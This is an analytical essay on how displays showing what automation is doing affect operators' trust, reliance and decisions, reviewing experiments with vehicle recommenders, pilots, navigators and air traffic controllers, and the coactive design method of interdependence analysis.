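Recording behaviour avoids the problem of wording, and researchers can do it on every mission. But an operator who accepts Plan A may have trusted it, reached the same conclusion independently or given up. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that address the second possibility by recording the person's answer before and after the advice. One of them, relative AI reliance, is the proportion of cases in which someone switches from a wrong first answer to a correct recommendation. However, asking for a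 first answer makes people think about the problem before they see the advice, which they may not do at work.

Researchers can use eye tracking to see where people look without asking them anything. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated monitoring task less often when they had more trust in its performance. It found no such relationship for trust based on process or purpose, so gaze may reveal only one part of trust. A busy operator also looks less at everything, so looking less at the automation doesn't necessarily indicate trust. Webb and Hunt add the practical limit that team members have to wear or carry the sensors.

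These methods measure calibration only if the researcher also knows how well the system performed in the same cases. That is easy in the laboratory, where experimenters choose the errors in advance. At work, it may take months to find out whether a recommendation was right, and sometimes people never find out.

### From visibility to calibrated trust

The argument that visibility leads to calibrated trust, and through it to better decisions, has five premises:

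1. What the display shows helps to predict the automation's errors.
2. The operator looks at it.
3. The operator understands it.
4. The operator's trust changes from case to case accordingly.
5. The operator's reliance follows that trust.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the five steps worked for 90% of the bad recommendations that reached it, the operator would reject 59% of all bad recommendations, about B's level. Experimenters have tested several of these steps, but all five are open to objections in principle.

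In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because that person could work out the explanation alone. In the vehicle task, the map and the figures already determine which vehicle is better, so an ideal operator would not need the bar graphs, or even the Recommender.

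Real operators have only 25 seconds, and the same paper accepts that explanations can help people extract information that is already in front of them. Its method also gives an upper limit on that benefit. In the vehicle task, someone who used the information perfectly would be right 100 times out of 100, and someone who ignored it and always chose Plan A would be right 75 times, so a display can add at most 25 right decisions to that policy. With a Recommender that was right 99% of the time, the limit would be one. The proof also assumes that the operator can see everything the model used. A display that reveals a sensor reading the operator could not otherwise get adds new information, and could help even an ideal operator.

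Operators who trust the system too much most need the display, but they may be the least likely to look at it, however good it is. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust reduces monitoring, so people notice fewer faults and trust the system even more.

Operators who look less may be acting sensibly. Lee and See cite Moray's suggestion that operators may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. If a check takes 10 seconds and one recommendation in four is wrong, finding each error takes 40 seconds of checking on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes 1,000 seconds. But operators can judge this balance only if they know the current error rate, and those who have stopped looking may not notice when it rises. The vehicle task gives them feedback after every mission, but many real jobs do not.

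Bainbridge's problem of checking also applies to trust. Lee and See think trust matters most when nobody can fully understand the system. An operator who could follow the whole calculation would have little need for trust, and showing it to one who can't may only impress them. Lee and See mention research in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

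But the operator may not need to understand the whole calculation. An operator can see that the rain symbol is missing without knowing how the Recommender combines its scores. Lee and See recommend showing intermediate results in a form that operators can follow, and suggest that a simpler but less capable system may sometimes be better. Suppose a simpler Recommender was right only 70% of the time, but its errors were so easy to spot that operators accepted 90% of its good advice and rejected 80% of its bad advice. They would be right 87 times out of 100, compared with 75 for B. Whether giving up capability can make errors that much easier to spot depends on the task, and Lee and See leave it as a question for research.

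**Case-by-case trust.** Trust changes slowly. Lee and See report that, in simulated process control, it fell after a fault and then recovered gradually, along an exponential curve. If the time constant were five missions, 82% of the drop caused by one error would remain at the next mission and 37% after five. The operator would then be wary of a recommendation because of an error in an unrelated earlier one. Yang and colleagues also found that trust stabilizes with repeated use, which is good for calibration on average but may be bad for resolution. Trust also depends partly on factors that have little to do with the system. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found effects of similar size for characteristics of the person (0.49 standard deviations) and of the automation (0.53), although in its correlational studies the automation mattered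 more.

People can nevertheless trust one part of a system and not another. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results also damaged trust more than a large constant error. An operator could therefore hold a stable attitude such as "good, except when it rains" and apply it differently to each mission. This works when errors follow a pattern that the display reveals, but is little help with a Recommender that miscalculates at random.

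**Reliance.** Whether an operator should rely on a recommendation depends on the operator's own accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose two operators both know that a recommendation has a 60% chance of being right, and both disagree with it. If one is right in 80% of such disagreements and the other in 30%, the first should reject it and the second should accept it, even though their trust is identical and perfectly calibrated. Lee and See accordingly treat self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance, and workload, effort and time can also affect whether people act on their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's calibration but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

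The premise can survive in a weaker form, in which reliance depends on the difference between operators' trust in the system and their confidence in themselves. The display or training must then also help operators learn how good their own judgement is. This version also allows for an operator who doesn't use trust at all. Someone who sees that the rain is missing, redoes the sum and chooses Plan B has made a good decision because of what was visible, whatever their attitude to the Recommender. Visibility could therefore improve decisions even if it often failed to do so through trust.

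Berger and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the operator to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI system decide independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. They calculated the method's results from recorded judgements and did not run it live. In all ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was also worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. Where relying on a wrong answer could kill someone, that difference may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

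## Experiments on showing operators what the automation is doing

Visibility can improve decisions through trust only if the display helps predict the automation's errors, operators look at it and understand it, and their trust, and then their reliance, change from case to case accordingly. The vehicle task is a favorable test of this argument because every error the Recommender makes appears in the high-transparency graph as a missing symbol or a wrong figure, which helps predict bad advice.

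### More good advice accepted, no more errors caught

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students each complete 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one. They varied the order, offered up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance and warned the students that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable". About half the students also saw the confidence labels.

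Among the 64 students who saw no labels, the fuller display raised the hit rate by 0.70 standard deviations and d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, by 0.39. These students also reached correct decisions faster, found the work slightly easier and reported more trust in the Recommender. But they did not reject more of its bad recommendations, and their bias shifted by 0.63 standard deviations towards agreeing with it. The 67 students with labels showed the same pattern of accuracy and bias, but their gains in speed and trust were not statistically reliable.

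People can get better at telling good advice from bad without catching more of the bad. Operator B in the earlier example accepted 80% of the good recommendations, rejected 60% of the bad ones and was right 75 times out of 100. If a fuller display raised B's acceptance of good recommendations to 90% and left rejection of bad ones unchanged, B's d′ would rise from 1.09 to 1.53 and B would be right 82 or 83 times out of 100. The whole gain would come from rejecting fewer good recommendations, and B would still accept 10 bad ones.

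With the same d′ and no change in bias, this operator would reject 17 of the 25 bad plans instead of 15, but would also accept fewer good ones and make about 81 correct decisions. The shift towards agreeing therefore makes sense if the system is usually right and the operator wants to make as many correct decisions as possible. It is a bad choice if sending the wrong vehicle is much worse than ignoring good advice.

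The bar graphs may have caused both effects. They show the Recommender's reasoning, but they also spare the operator the arithmetic, because each bar gives a final score that already includes the weather. That score is usually right when the advice is good, so an operator who reads it off saves time and accepts the right plan, but it is wrong when the Recommender has left out the rain. This would explain why students worked faster and accepted more good advice without catching more errors, but the experiment did not test it.

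The rise in trust is hard to interpret. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions with either display, so students who trusted it more with the fuller display were not responding to a better system. They may have trusted it too little before, but the questionnaire cannot establish this because it recorded agreement with six statements on a five-point scale, which cannot be compared directly with an accuracy rate of 75%. Students also filled it in only after each block of 100 missions, so it does not show whether their trust changed between good and bad recommendations.

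### Whether operators look

The errors were visible, but the students did not reject more of them, so the argument must have failed at a later step, probably the one where people look for errors. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked the automation less when it was more transparent, and their decisions were no more accurate. High-risk missions normally slowed people down, but greater transparency removed that delay.

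The paper counts the reduced checking and faster decisions as benefits, which they are when the advice is good. But the fuller display did not lead people to reject more bad advice. They rejected more of it on high-risk missions, where they also checked more and worked harder.

People also seem to examine a display more closely when they expect errors. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automation was. In low-reliability blocks, a more transparent display helped people reject bad advice and accept good advice. In high-reliability blocks, it did not make them less likely to accept bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people did not examine the display closely enough when they thought the automation was reliable. This fits Moray's idea that operators weigh the effort of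 checking against the chance of finding a fault.

Other experiments with uninhabited vehicles mostly found the same pattern. In two earlier experiments by Tatasciore's group, one with time pressure and one with additional tasks, greater transparency improved people's sensitivity, mainly because they accepted more good advice. It also increased their tendency to agree with the advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, people rejected less bad advice when transparency was greater, and their sensitivity fell.

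### Confidence labels

A label such as "somewhat confident" might help operators judge when a check is worth the effort. Tatasciore and colleagues expected students to study the graph more closely, and benefit from it most, on missions where the Recommender reported lower confidence.

The students did use the labels. On "somewhat confident" missions they accepted less of the good advice, rejected more of the bad, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their bias differed between the two labels by 1.01 standard deviations with the low-transparency display and 0.72 with the high-transparency one. But d′ did not differ between the two kinds of mission, and the graph did not help more when confidence was low. Students with labels did no better overall than students without them. The two labels appeared equally often, so extra caution on half the missions roughly cancelled extra agreement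 on the other half.

This is good evidence for one part of the argument, since students' reliance changed from mission to mission in response to the labels on the screen. But the labels did not help students pick out the wrong recommendations within each group.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose study Tatasciore and colleagues compare with their own, had more success. They gave pilots a decision aid for in-flight icing, and pilots who saw its changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The results probably differ because low confidence was a better reason to reject advice from the icing aid than from the Recommender. The icing aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases and 25% of low-confidence cases. Since there were two options, a pilot who rejected every low-confidence recommendation would be right in 75% of those cases. The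 Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice was right on 60% of missions, so a student who always rejected it would be right only 40% of the time.

Some of the pilots reported using that strategy, so they also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct. If a label is informative enough to act on directly, it can improve decisions even when nobody understands the automation.

The rest of the evidence on confidence is mixed. In experiments from 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. They used an aid's advice no better when it came with a level of certainty, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds. In studies of alarms, graded warnings such as "potentially too high" did help. People in those studies also had a second task, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information is more useful to people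 with little time to check.

A confidence label can also mislead. A Recommender that has no information about the rain cannot lower its confidence to account for it, so it could label its worst advice "highly confident".

### Army pilots, workload and handoffs

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied 24 US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, as they did four tasks at once. The aviators responded to warning lights, changed radio settings on spoken instructions, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks and scored about 80 to 85% on them, roughly the level of a novice or slightly better.

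A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from the jobs in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the job whose removal would help most. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, the software picked a job to give back to the pilot.

Vogl and colleagues varied how these handoffs of control took place. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced version, the software made the handoff and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it. They also varied the display. The transparent version had the switches and an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave pilots some control over how the software made its choices. The opaque version had only the switches. Every pilot flew all four combinations for ten minutes each.

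Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload, that voluntary handoffs did more for trust than transparency did, and that the opaque display with voluntary handoffs was the best combination. They recommend it as the default for demanding operations, with explanations on request or during training. Their averages fit only part of this. Some scores in their report have reversed signs, which the following table undoes:

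| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating after the flight, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Understanding the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
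| Anticipating what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of looking time on the fuel job while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Rating of the automation's performance, 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

The claim that transparency raised workload comes from a statistical test that combined ten measures. The display reliably affected only two of them individually, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score. Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made both worse, but according to the scoring they describe, both were better with it. The pilots' workload ratings, during and after the flight, hardly differed between displays.

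One possible cause is principal components analysis, the method used to combine the measures. It does not fix which end of a combined score means "more", so a score can come out reversed. This is a guess, but as long as the text and the averages disagree, the experiment is only weak evidence that transparent displays increase workload or that they reduce it.

The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues froze the simulation at intervals and asked the pilots questions. Pilots understood the situation better with the opaque display, as the researchers conclude. The researchers also report that pilots anticipated events better with it, but the averages show a large difference in the opposite direction.

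The evidence on handoffs is more consistent. With voluntary handoffs, pilots understood the situation better and scored higher on the radio job, whichever display they had. One of the questions was which jobs had been automated in the previous round. Deciding on handoffs is one way to learn this, so pilots who had operated the switches would naturally know the answer better than pilots whose jobs were handed off without their input.

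The evidence for an effect on trust comes mostly from where the pilots looked. They spent less time watching the fuel job while it was automated if they had handed it over themselves, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. This was the only individual trust measure with a reliable effect, and it was barely statistically significant; the trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference. Pilots in the forced condition also had a reason besides distrust to keep watching the fuel, since the software could return the job at any moment. The gaze data therefore show that voluntary handoffs reduced monitoring, but not necessarily that they increased trust.

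The experiment provides little evidence on whether visibility helps operators catch errors, because the panel did not show errors. It showed pilots the software's reasons for taking over the radio, but not whether the software had just set the wrong frequency. A pilot could have understood everything on the panel and still had no way to predict the automation's mistakes.

### Ship navigators and air traffic controllers

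In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis based on this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, presents the results as support for transparency.

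How the researchers designed the display may matter as much as the result. According to the thesis, they first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid a collision. They then developed the display in workshops with five navigators and arranged the system's reasoning in layers. The display therefore added information that navigators already look for in their work.

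This study is the best support here for the premise that operators can understand what they see. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, since the navigators' job was to interpret the system's information, not to sail the ship. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite it when they advise care with transparency in time-critical tasks. A display that improves understanding can still take too long to read when two ships are closing on each other.

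*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK researchers asked air traffic controllers to watch two software agents direct simulated traffic and to say what they were thinking. The agents issue clearances, which are instructions to change an aircraft's height or heading. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only the next clearance. The other, Falcon, jointly calculates the best plans for an aircraft and the others that affect it. For both agents, the display marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant to its decision and listed the clearances the agent had issued. It also showed Falcon's plans.

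The display let the controllers diagnose specific mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because it was in a catch-up with another. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate an aircraft takes 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft at similar heights. Hawk's clearances alone would have shown an observer that it was being cautious, but not why.

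Hawk still sometimes confused the controllers. It kept giving headings to one flight when they would have returned the flight to its own navigation, and they could not work out why. Falcon's complete plans were useful but took more effort to understand, and one controller said of its display that "it is a lot to interpret".

Seeing more did not make the controllers trust the agents more. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and Procter and colleagues note that controllers may distrust a transparent and safe agent if it does not work to their standards. This is how calibration should work when trust has been too high. It also complicates the idea of a single trust gap, because an agent can deserve trust to keep aircraft apart but not to run a sector well.

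Trust also grew or declined over several cases. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Earlier errors may have been biasing the controller's later judgements, which would reduce resolution. But the failures were of the same kind, so the controller may instead have been learning when to distrust the agent.

Procter and colleagues present these findings as preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. Nobody in the study had to accept or reject a clearance, so the study shows how experts form an opinion of an agent but not whether they would act on that opinion during a shift.

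### Three reviews, three answers

Reviews of such experiments have reached different conclusions. The most favourable of the three major reviews is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, which covers studies published from 2000 to the start of 2021. It screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, about half of them military. It found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an automated proposal or supervised the automation. It did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored the automation.

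They reached this conclusion by recording whether each result was an improvement, a decline or no effect. That method is easy to follow, but it weights small and large studies equally and ignores the size of each effect. It also records "no effect" when a study was too small to detect one.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined the results of many more studies in a meta-analysis, 81 by Rajabiyazdi's count. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the reviews that link transparency with more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. Rajabiyazdi, however, describes its statistical claims as partial and says that it does not specify a basis for comparing the studies. Including more studies is not much help if the displays being averaged have little in common.

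Rajabiyazdi therefore set stricter conditions, accepting only randomised experiments in which the extra information was about the automation. She found 46, of which 30 measured task performance, 38 measured trust and 12 measured situation awareness. She then sorted them by how much information each display added. Her first comparison covered experiments that added one type of information, such as the automation's status, to what the control group saw.

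Ten experiments qualified for that comparison, and Rajabiyazdi concludes from them that we cannot say transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help, since the average of ten varied experiments can be too uncertain to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

Her method also separates two things a designer might confuse: the average effect of displays and the prediction interval, which is the range of effects to expect from a new display. Suppose the true average is a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, and the true effects of individual displays vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95% of new displays would then have an effect between −0.5 and +1.1, and about 23% would make performance worse, so a designer who accepts the average would still have good reason to test a new display.

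Rajabiyazdi notes that many papers did not report their data in a usable form, and that at the time of her talk she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies, checked whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished, or combined the results on trust, workload and situation awareness. Her ten experiments therefore do not refute the more favourable reviews, but they do show that those reviews are a poor basis for expecting any particular display to help.

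### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters chose to show. The Recommender's graph shows the exact calculation behind each proposal. The pilots' panel explains the timing of a handoff. In her maintenance experiment, Rajabiyazdi gave 24 chemical engineering students factor weights, decision rules or both, and found no evidence that these explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. Only the Recommender's graph lets an operator with no special knowledge compare each step with the facts on a map, though researchers call all of these displays transparent.

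Operators can also get this information before the task instead of on the screen. In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a ship collision-avoidance aid, the researchers told some participants in advance which features of the situation the aid took into account. Those participants followed its advice more often and performed better. This approach avoids one drawback of a fuller display, which is that operators have more to read during the task. But following advice more often improves performance whenever the aid is better than the person, so the gain does not show that participants got better at recognising the aid's errors.

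Differences between the operators' tasks could explain why the 17-study review reached firmer conclusions about proposals and supervision than about monitoring. An operator who has to accept or reject a proposal knows when to look and what to compare. A supervisor of several jobs first has to notice that something needs attention, and a person who only monitors may have no decision to make.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe a further difficulty in real workplaces, citing research by Skraaning and Jamieson on nuclear plant control. That research suggests that revealing the workings of one component is fairly simple, but that making a whole system transparent can change people's roles and how they divide the work, with effects the designers did not expect.

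**Workload and display integration.** Extra information can reduce an operator's workload or add to it. The Recommender's bars saved the students some arithmetic, which may be why they found the task easier. A separate panel can add work because a pilot who is tracking a target has to look away to read it. The 17-study review identifies integration with the main display as one source of the differences it found. The Recommender's graph is also separate from the map, and operators have to compare the two to find a missing symbol. Integration might therefore improve the Recommender.

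Experimenters also use different measures of success. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues in which people given more information about a machine-learning system said they understood it better but performed worse. Judged by the self-reports alone, the display would have seemed to work. She also cites research by Skraaning and Jamieson in which, as the automation became more capable, operators had well-calibrated trust but the worst performance. That result counts against the last step of the argument, from trust to reliance and better decisions, but not against the earlier steps.

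Even a simple count of right decisions can hide the errors that matter most. If the Recommender is right 75 times in 100, a display that raises the acceptance of good advice by 10 percentage points adds 7.5 right decisions per 100, while one that raises the rejection of bad advice by the same amount adds 2.5. If the Recommender is right 95 times in 100, the gains are 9.5 and 0.5. As the automation improves, a display can raise the average score more by persuading people to agree, and the score becomes a weaker measure of whether they would notice a failure.

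## Deciding in the design what each party must see

Like these experimenters, the designer of a new system has to choose what to display, often before there is anything to test. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the designer work out step by step what the person and the machine will need from each other, and derive the displays and controls from that. The main tool of coactive design is interdependence analysis, a table that the designer fills in for each task.

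### What the parties need from each other

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard from soft interdependence. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependence on a helper for anything heavier. In soft interdependence, one party could manage alone but would do better with the other's help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. The Recommender in the vehicle task can always produce a proposal by itself, so its need for the operator's view of the map is soft. Designers can easily overlook soft needs because the machine still runs when they are not met.

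To support either kind, a system needs three properties, each of which applies in both directions.

Observability means that each party can see the relevant facts about the other's status and what it knows of the task, the team and the surroundings. The operator needs to see which conditions the Recommender has counted. The software may need a record of which conditions the operator has already checked. Johnson and colleagues include the ability to interpret signals in observability, so a symbol the operator can't understand doesn't meet the requirement.

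Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. An operator can take 20 seconds over a decision if the Recommender never sends a vehicle by itself. Software that schedules the next mission can rely on the operator to answer within 25 seconds. Training or a prior agreement can provide much of this predictability without a display.

Directability means each party can influence what the other does. An operator directs the Recommender by correcting it, and the Recommender directs the operator by giving a warning. The SAT levels describe what a display shows the operator, so they don't cover directability.

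Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide only as much of these properties as is needed for the kinds of help the designers have decided to support, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Filling in the table

The designer first breaks the task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, such as knowledge, skill, sensing or time. The designer then lists the possible arrangements of who performs a step and who supports it. With one person and one machine there are two, since either can perform while the other supports.

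Johnson and colleagues then rate each performer and supporter with one of four colours, which have different meanings for the two roles. A performer's colour shows whether it can do the step reliably, can do it unreliably, can contribute but not finish it, or can't do it at all. A supporter's colour shows whether its help is necessary, would improve reliability, would save time or is impossible.

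A designer might rate the vehicle task like this:

| Step | Recommender performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Recommender supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read each vehicle's figures and their weights | Can do it | No useful help | Can do it | Saves time |
| Find the conditions that affect each route | Unreliable: may miss rain | Improves reliability by checking the map | Unreliable when hurried | Improves reliability by pointing out conditions |
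| Adjust the figures for those conditions | Unreliable | Improves reliability by checking the amounts | Unreliable when hurried | Improves reliability by doing the sum |
| Weigh the adjusted figures and pick a vehicle | Can do it | No useful help | Unreliable when hurried | Improves reliability by doing the sum |
| Send the vehicle | Could do it but has no authority | Necessary: must decide | Can do it | Improves reliability by showing the time left |

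The designer now looks for a weakness in one party that the other can make up for. In the second row, the Recommender may miss the rain and the operator can see it on the map. If the designer decides to support that kind of help, two requirements follow:

- While the operator can still choose, the display must show which conditions the Recommender has counted for each vehicle, in a form that is easy to compare with the map.
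- The operator must have a way to add a missing condition and get a new recommendation.

The display could meet this requirement by showing a tick on each condition on the map that the Recommender has counted. The rain would have no tick, so the operator would see the omission where the rain appears on the map. Operators would no longer need to compare the map with a separate graph.

The second requirement follows from the next two rows of the table, where the operator is rated unreliable at both steps. Without a control for adding the rain, the operator has to do both steps mentally. The control would make the software do the sum instead. Tatasciore and colleagues did not test such a control, so it is unknown whether it would lead operators to reject more bad advice.

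Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with an earlier robot, built by Fong (2001), that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When uncertain, it sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot, and the operator could predict that the robot would ask. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

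This solution would not work for the rain. Fong's robot could detect its own uncertainty, but if the Recommender has missed the rain, nothing would trigger a question about it. The designer therefore has to show the counted conditions on every mission, including the many where nothing is wrong, which takes more of the operator's attention than Fong's design did.

Each remedy can also create a new need. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person gets a guide dog to help with navigation and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Once the operator can add rain, the display must confirm that the Recommender has accepted the correction and show whether its choice has changed, all within the same 25 seconds. The designer therefore goes back to the table after each change.

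### Levels of automation

Engineers have more often begun by dividing the work between person and machine. A scale called levels of automation describes this division, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still calls a ten-level version canonical. At level 1, the person does everything unaided. At level 5, the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the proposal before acting. At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

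The Recommender is roughly at level 5. A version that sent the Plan A vehicle when time ran out would be at level 6, so the scale captures an important difference in authority. But the low- and high-transparency displays are both at level 5, so a designer who used only the scale would have no reason to show the operator which conditions the Recommender had counted.

Mirsky and colleagues note that authority can also differ between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Rating these stages separately is closer to a table of steps, and would place the Recommender high on analysis and low on decision. But analysis would still look like the Recommender's job alone, even though the operator has a fact to contribute to it.

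Johnson and colleagues make this objection to task allocation in general, because assigning the parts of a task leaves out the coordination between them. Adaptive automation, which moves jobs between person and machine during the work, as in the experiment with Army aviators, doesn't remove the problem. The software has to determine what to move and when, and the effect of a move on the rest of the system is hard to predict.

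The two approaches are compatible, however. Every arrangement in an interdependence table allocates work, and a designer can pick a level of automation for each step and then use the table to see what that choice requires.

### A robot, a hose and a script

Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each of the 26 qualifying teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, drove a car and attached a hose to a spigot. Every task came in five versions that the teams had not seen beforehand. Commands and images took at least half a second to travel, and DARPA limited the data that teams could exchange with the robot, to encourage them to make it more autonomous.

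The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used the table to decide where to spend its nine months of preparation. With a half-second delay, operators could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a great deal of work into making it walk reliably. Recognising the hose was easy for a person and hard for software, so it left that to the operator, who placed a virtual hose in a 3D model of the scene.

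The virtual hose also let the operator see drift in the robot's estimate of its own position, which would otherwise have been hard to notice. When the estimate drifted, the hose moved out of line with the sensor data, and the operator could correct the mismatch by dragging the hose back into place. The team made 34 such adjustments.

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. The replays often failed because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. Operators could now anticipate problems, but they could only abort and write a new script. In the version the team kept, operators could also modify, repeat or skip a step.

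In the competition, the team used 50 scripts over five hose runs. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the operators recovered each time. The other 42 succeeded, a rate of 84%. At that rate, a run of ten scripts would succeed only about 17% of the time without recovery, assuming every script was essential and failures were independent. The 17% is an overestimate, because the scripts counted as successes include some that operators had corrected.

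The hose runs also show why designers should be careful about removing controls that people seldom use. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a virtual arm that turned red when a position was out of reach. They gave the other 1% by controlling the joints individually, but according to the team, three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. The result shows that engineers can build a capable system with the method under time pressure. It is weak evidence that the table caused the win, because the method's inventors were on the winning team and no comparable team worked without it. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same features. The history of the script is better evidence for the underlying idea, because the task stayed the same while the controls changed.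 However, the team does not give failure rates for the earlier versions.

*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in all three phases of the wider competition. Its rivals seem to have arrived at similar designs in other ways. The Robot Report places IHMC second to Team KAIST in a later round and describes the third-placed team's approach as similar to IHMC's. It also describes IHMC's approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy", one of the ideas that coactive design was meant to improve on.

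Other uses of interdependence analysis are further from a working system with people in it. Drake and colleagues included it in a design study for a crewed aircraft that launches an uninhabited one. The study produced requirements and a conceptual design. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) turns the same principles into joint activity graphs, which software can consult during the work to determine who needs which information. It demonstrates the graphs in a game of capture-the-flag between teams of uninhabited air and ground vehicles, so it provides little evidence about what a human operator needs to see.

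### Whether the ratings can be trusted

In the vehicle table, the ratings for the Recommender are well founded because the experimenters decided what errors it would make. The ratings for the operator are partly guesses, because the students' accuracy without the Recommender doesn't show whether they tended to overlook conditions or get the sum wrong. Two designers could reasonably rate the operator differently, which matters because a designer must provide support rated "necessary", while support that "improves reliability" is optional.

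The ratings are also coarse. A component that fails on one mission in four and one that fails on one in 1,000 are both rated "unreliable", although over 100 missions the first will produce about 25 errors and the second probably none. A designer with ten such cells and one small screen needs to know how often each failure happens and how much harm it does.

Johnson and colleagues present the table as a way to find options and expect designers to revise the ratings as the system develops. They concede that choosing a mechanism to meet a requirement will probably remain more of an art than a science. These are fair reasons to use the table as an aid to thinking, but they do not show that two teams would derive the same requirements from it. Designers can replace some of the guesses with measurements, for example by testing how often operators find every condition on the map in 25 seconds.

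A more serious problem is that the ratings record only what people *can* do. An operator with the high-transparency display can check for missing rain, but the students did not reject more bad advice with it. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) therefore adds two questions to the table: whether each party is willing to do the step, and whether outside factors allow it. In its kitchen example, a person will peel potatoes with a machine's help but not alone, and the machine is not allowed to hold a knife.

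Both additions would improve the vehicle table. The designer could record the Recommender's lack of authority under the question about outside factors, since it is awkward to enter as a capacity. The question about willingness would prompt the designer to ask whether operators will keep checking after a long run of good advice. But Centeio Jorge and colleagues answer each question with a tick or a cross, and willingness to check is a matter of degree and can change during a shift.

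### How large the table grows

If every member of a team can perform every step, with all the others in support, a team of *n* members needs *n*² ratings for each row. A task with 40 rows would therefore take 160 ratings for one operator and one machine, at four per row, and 1,000 for a team of five, at 25 per row. Designers can also keep splitting steps into smaller ones, which adds rows.

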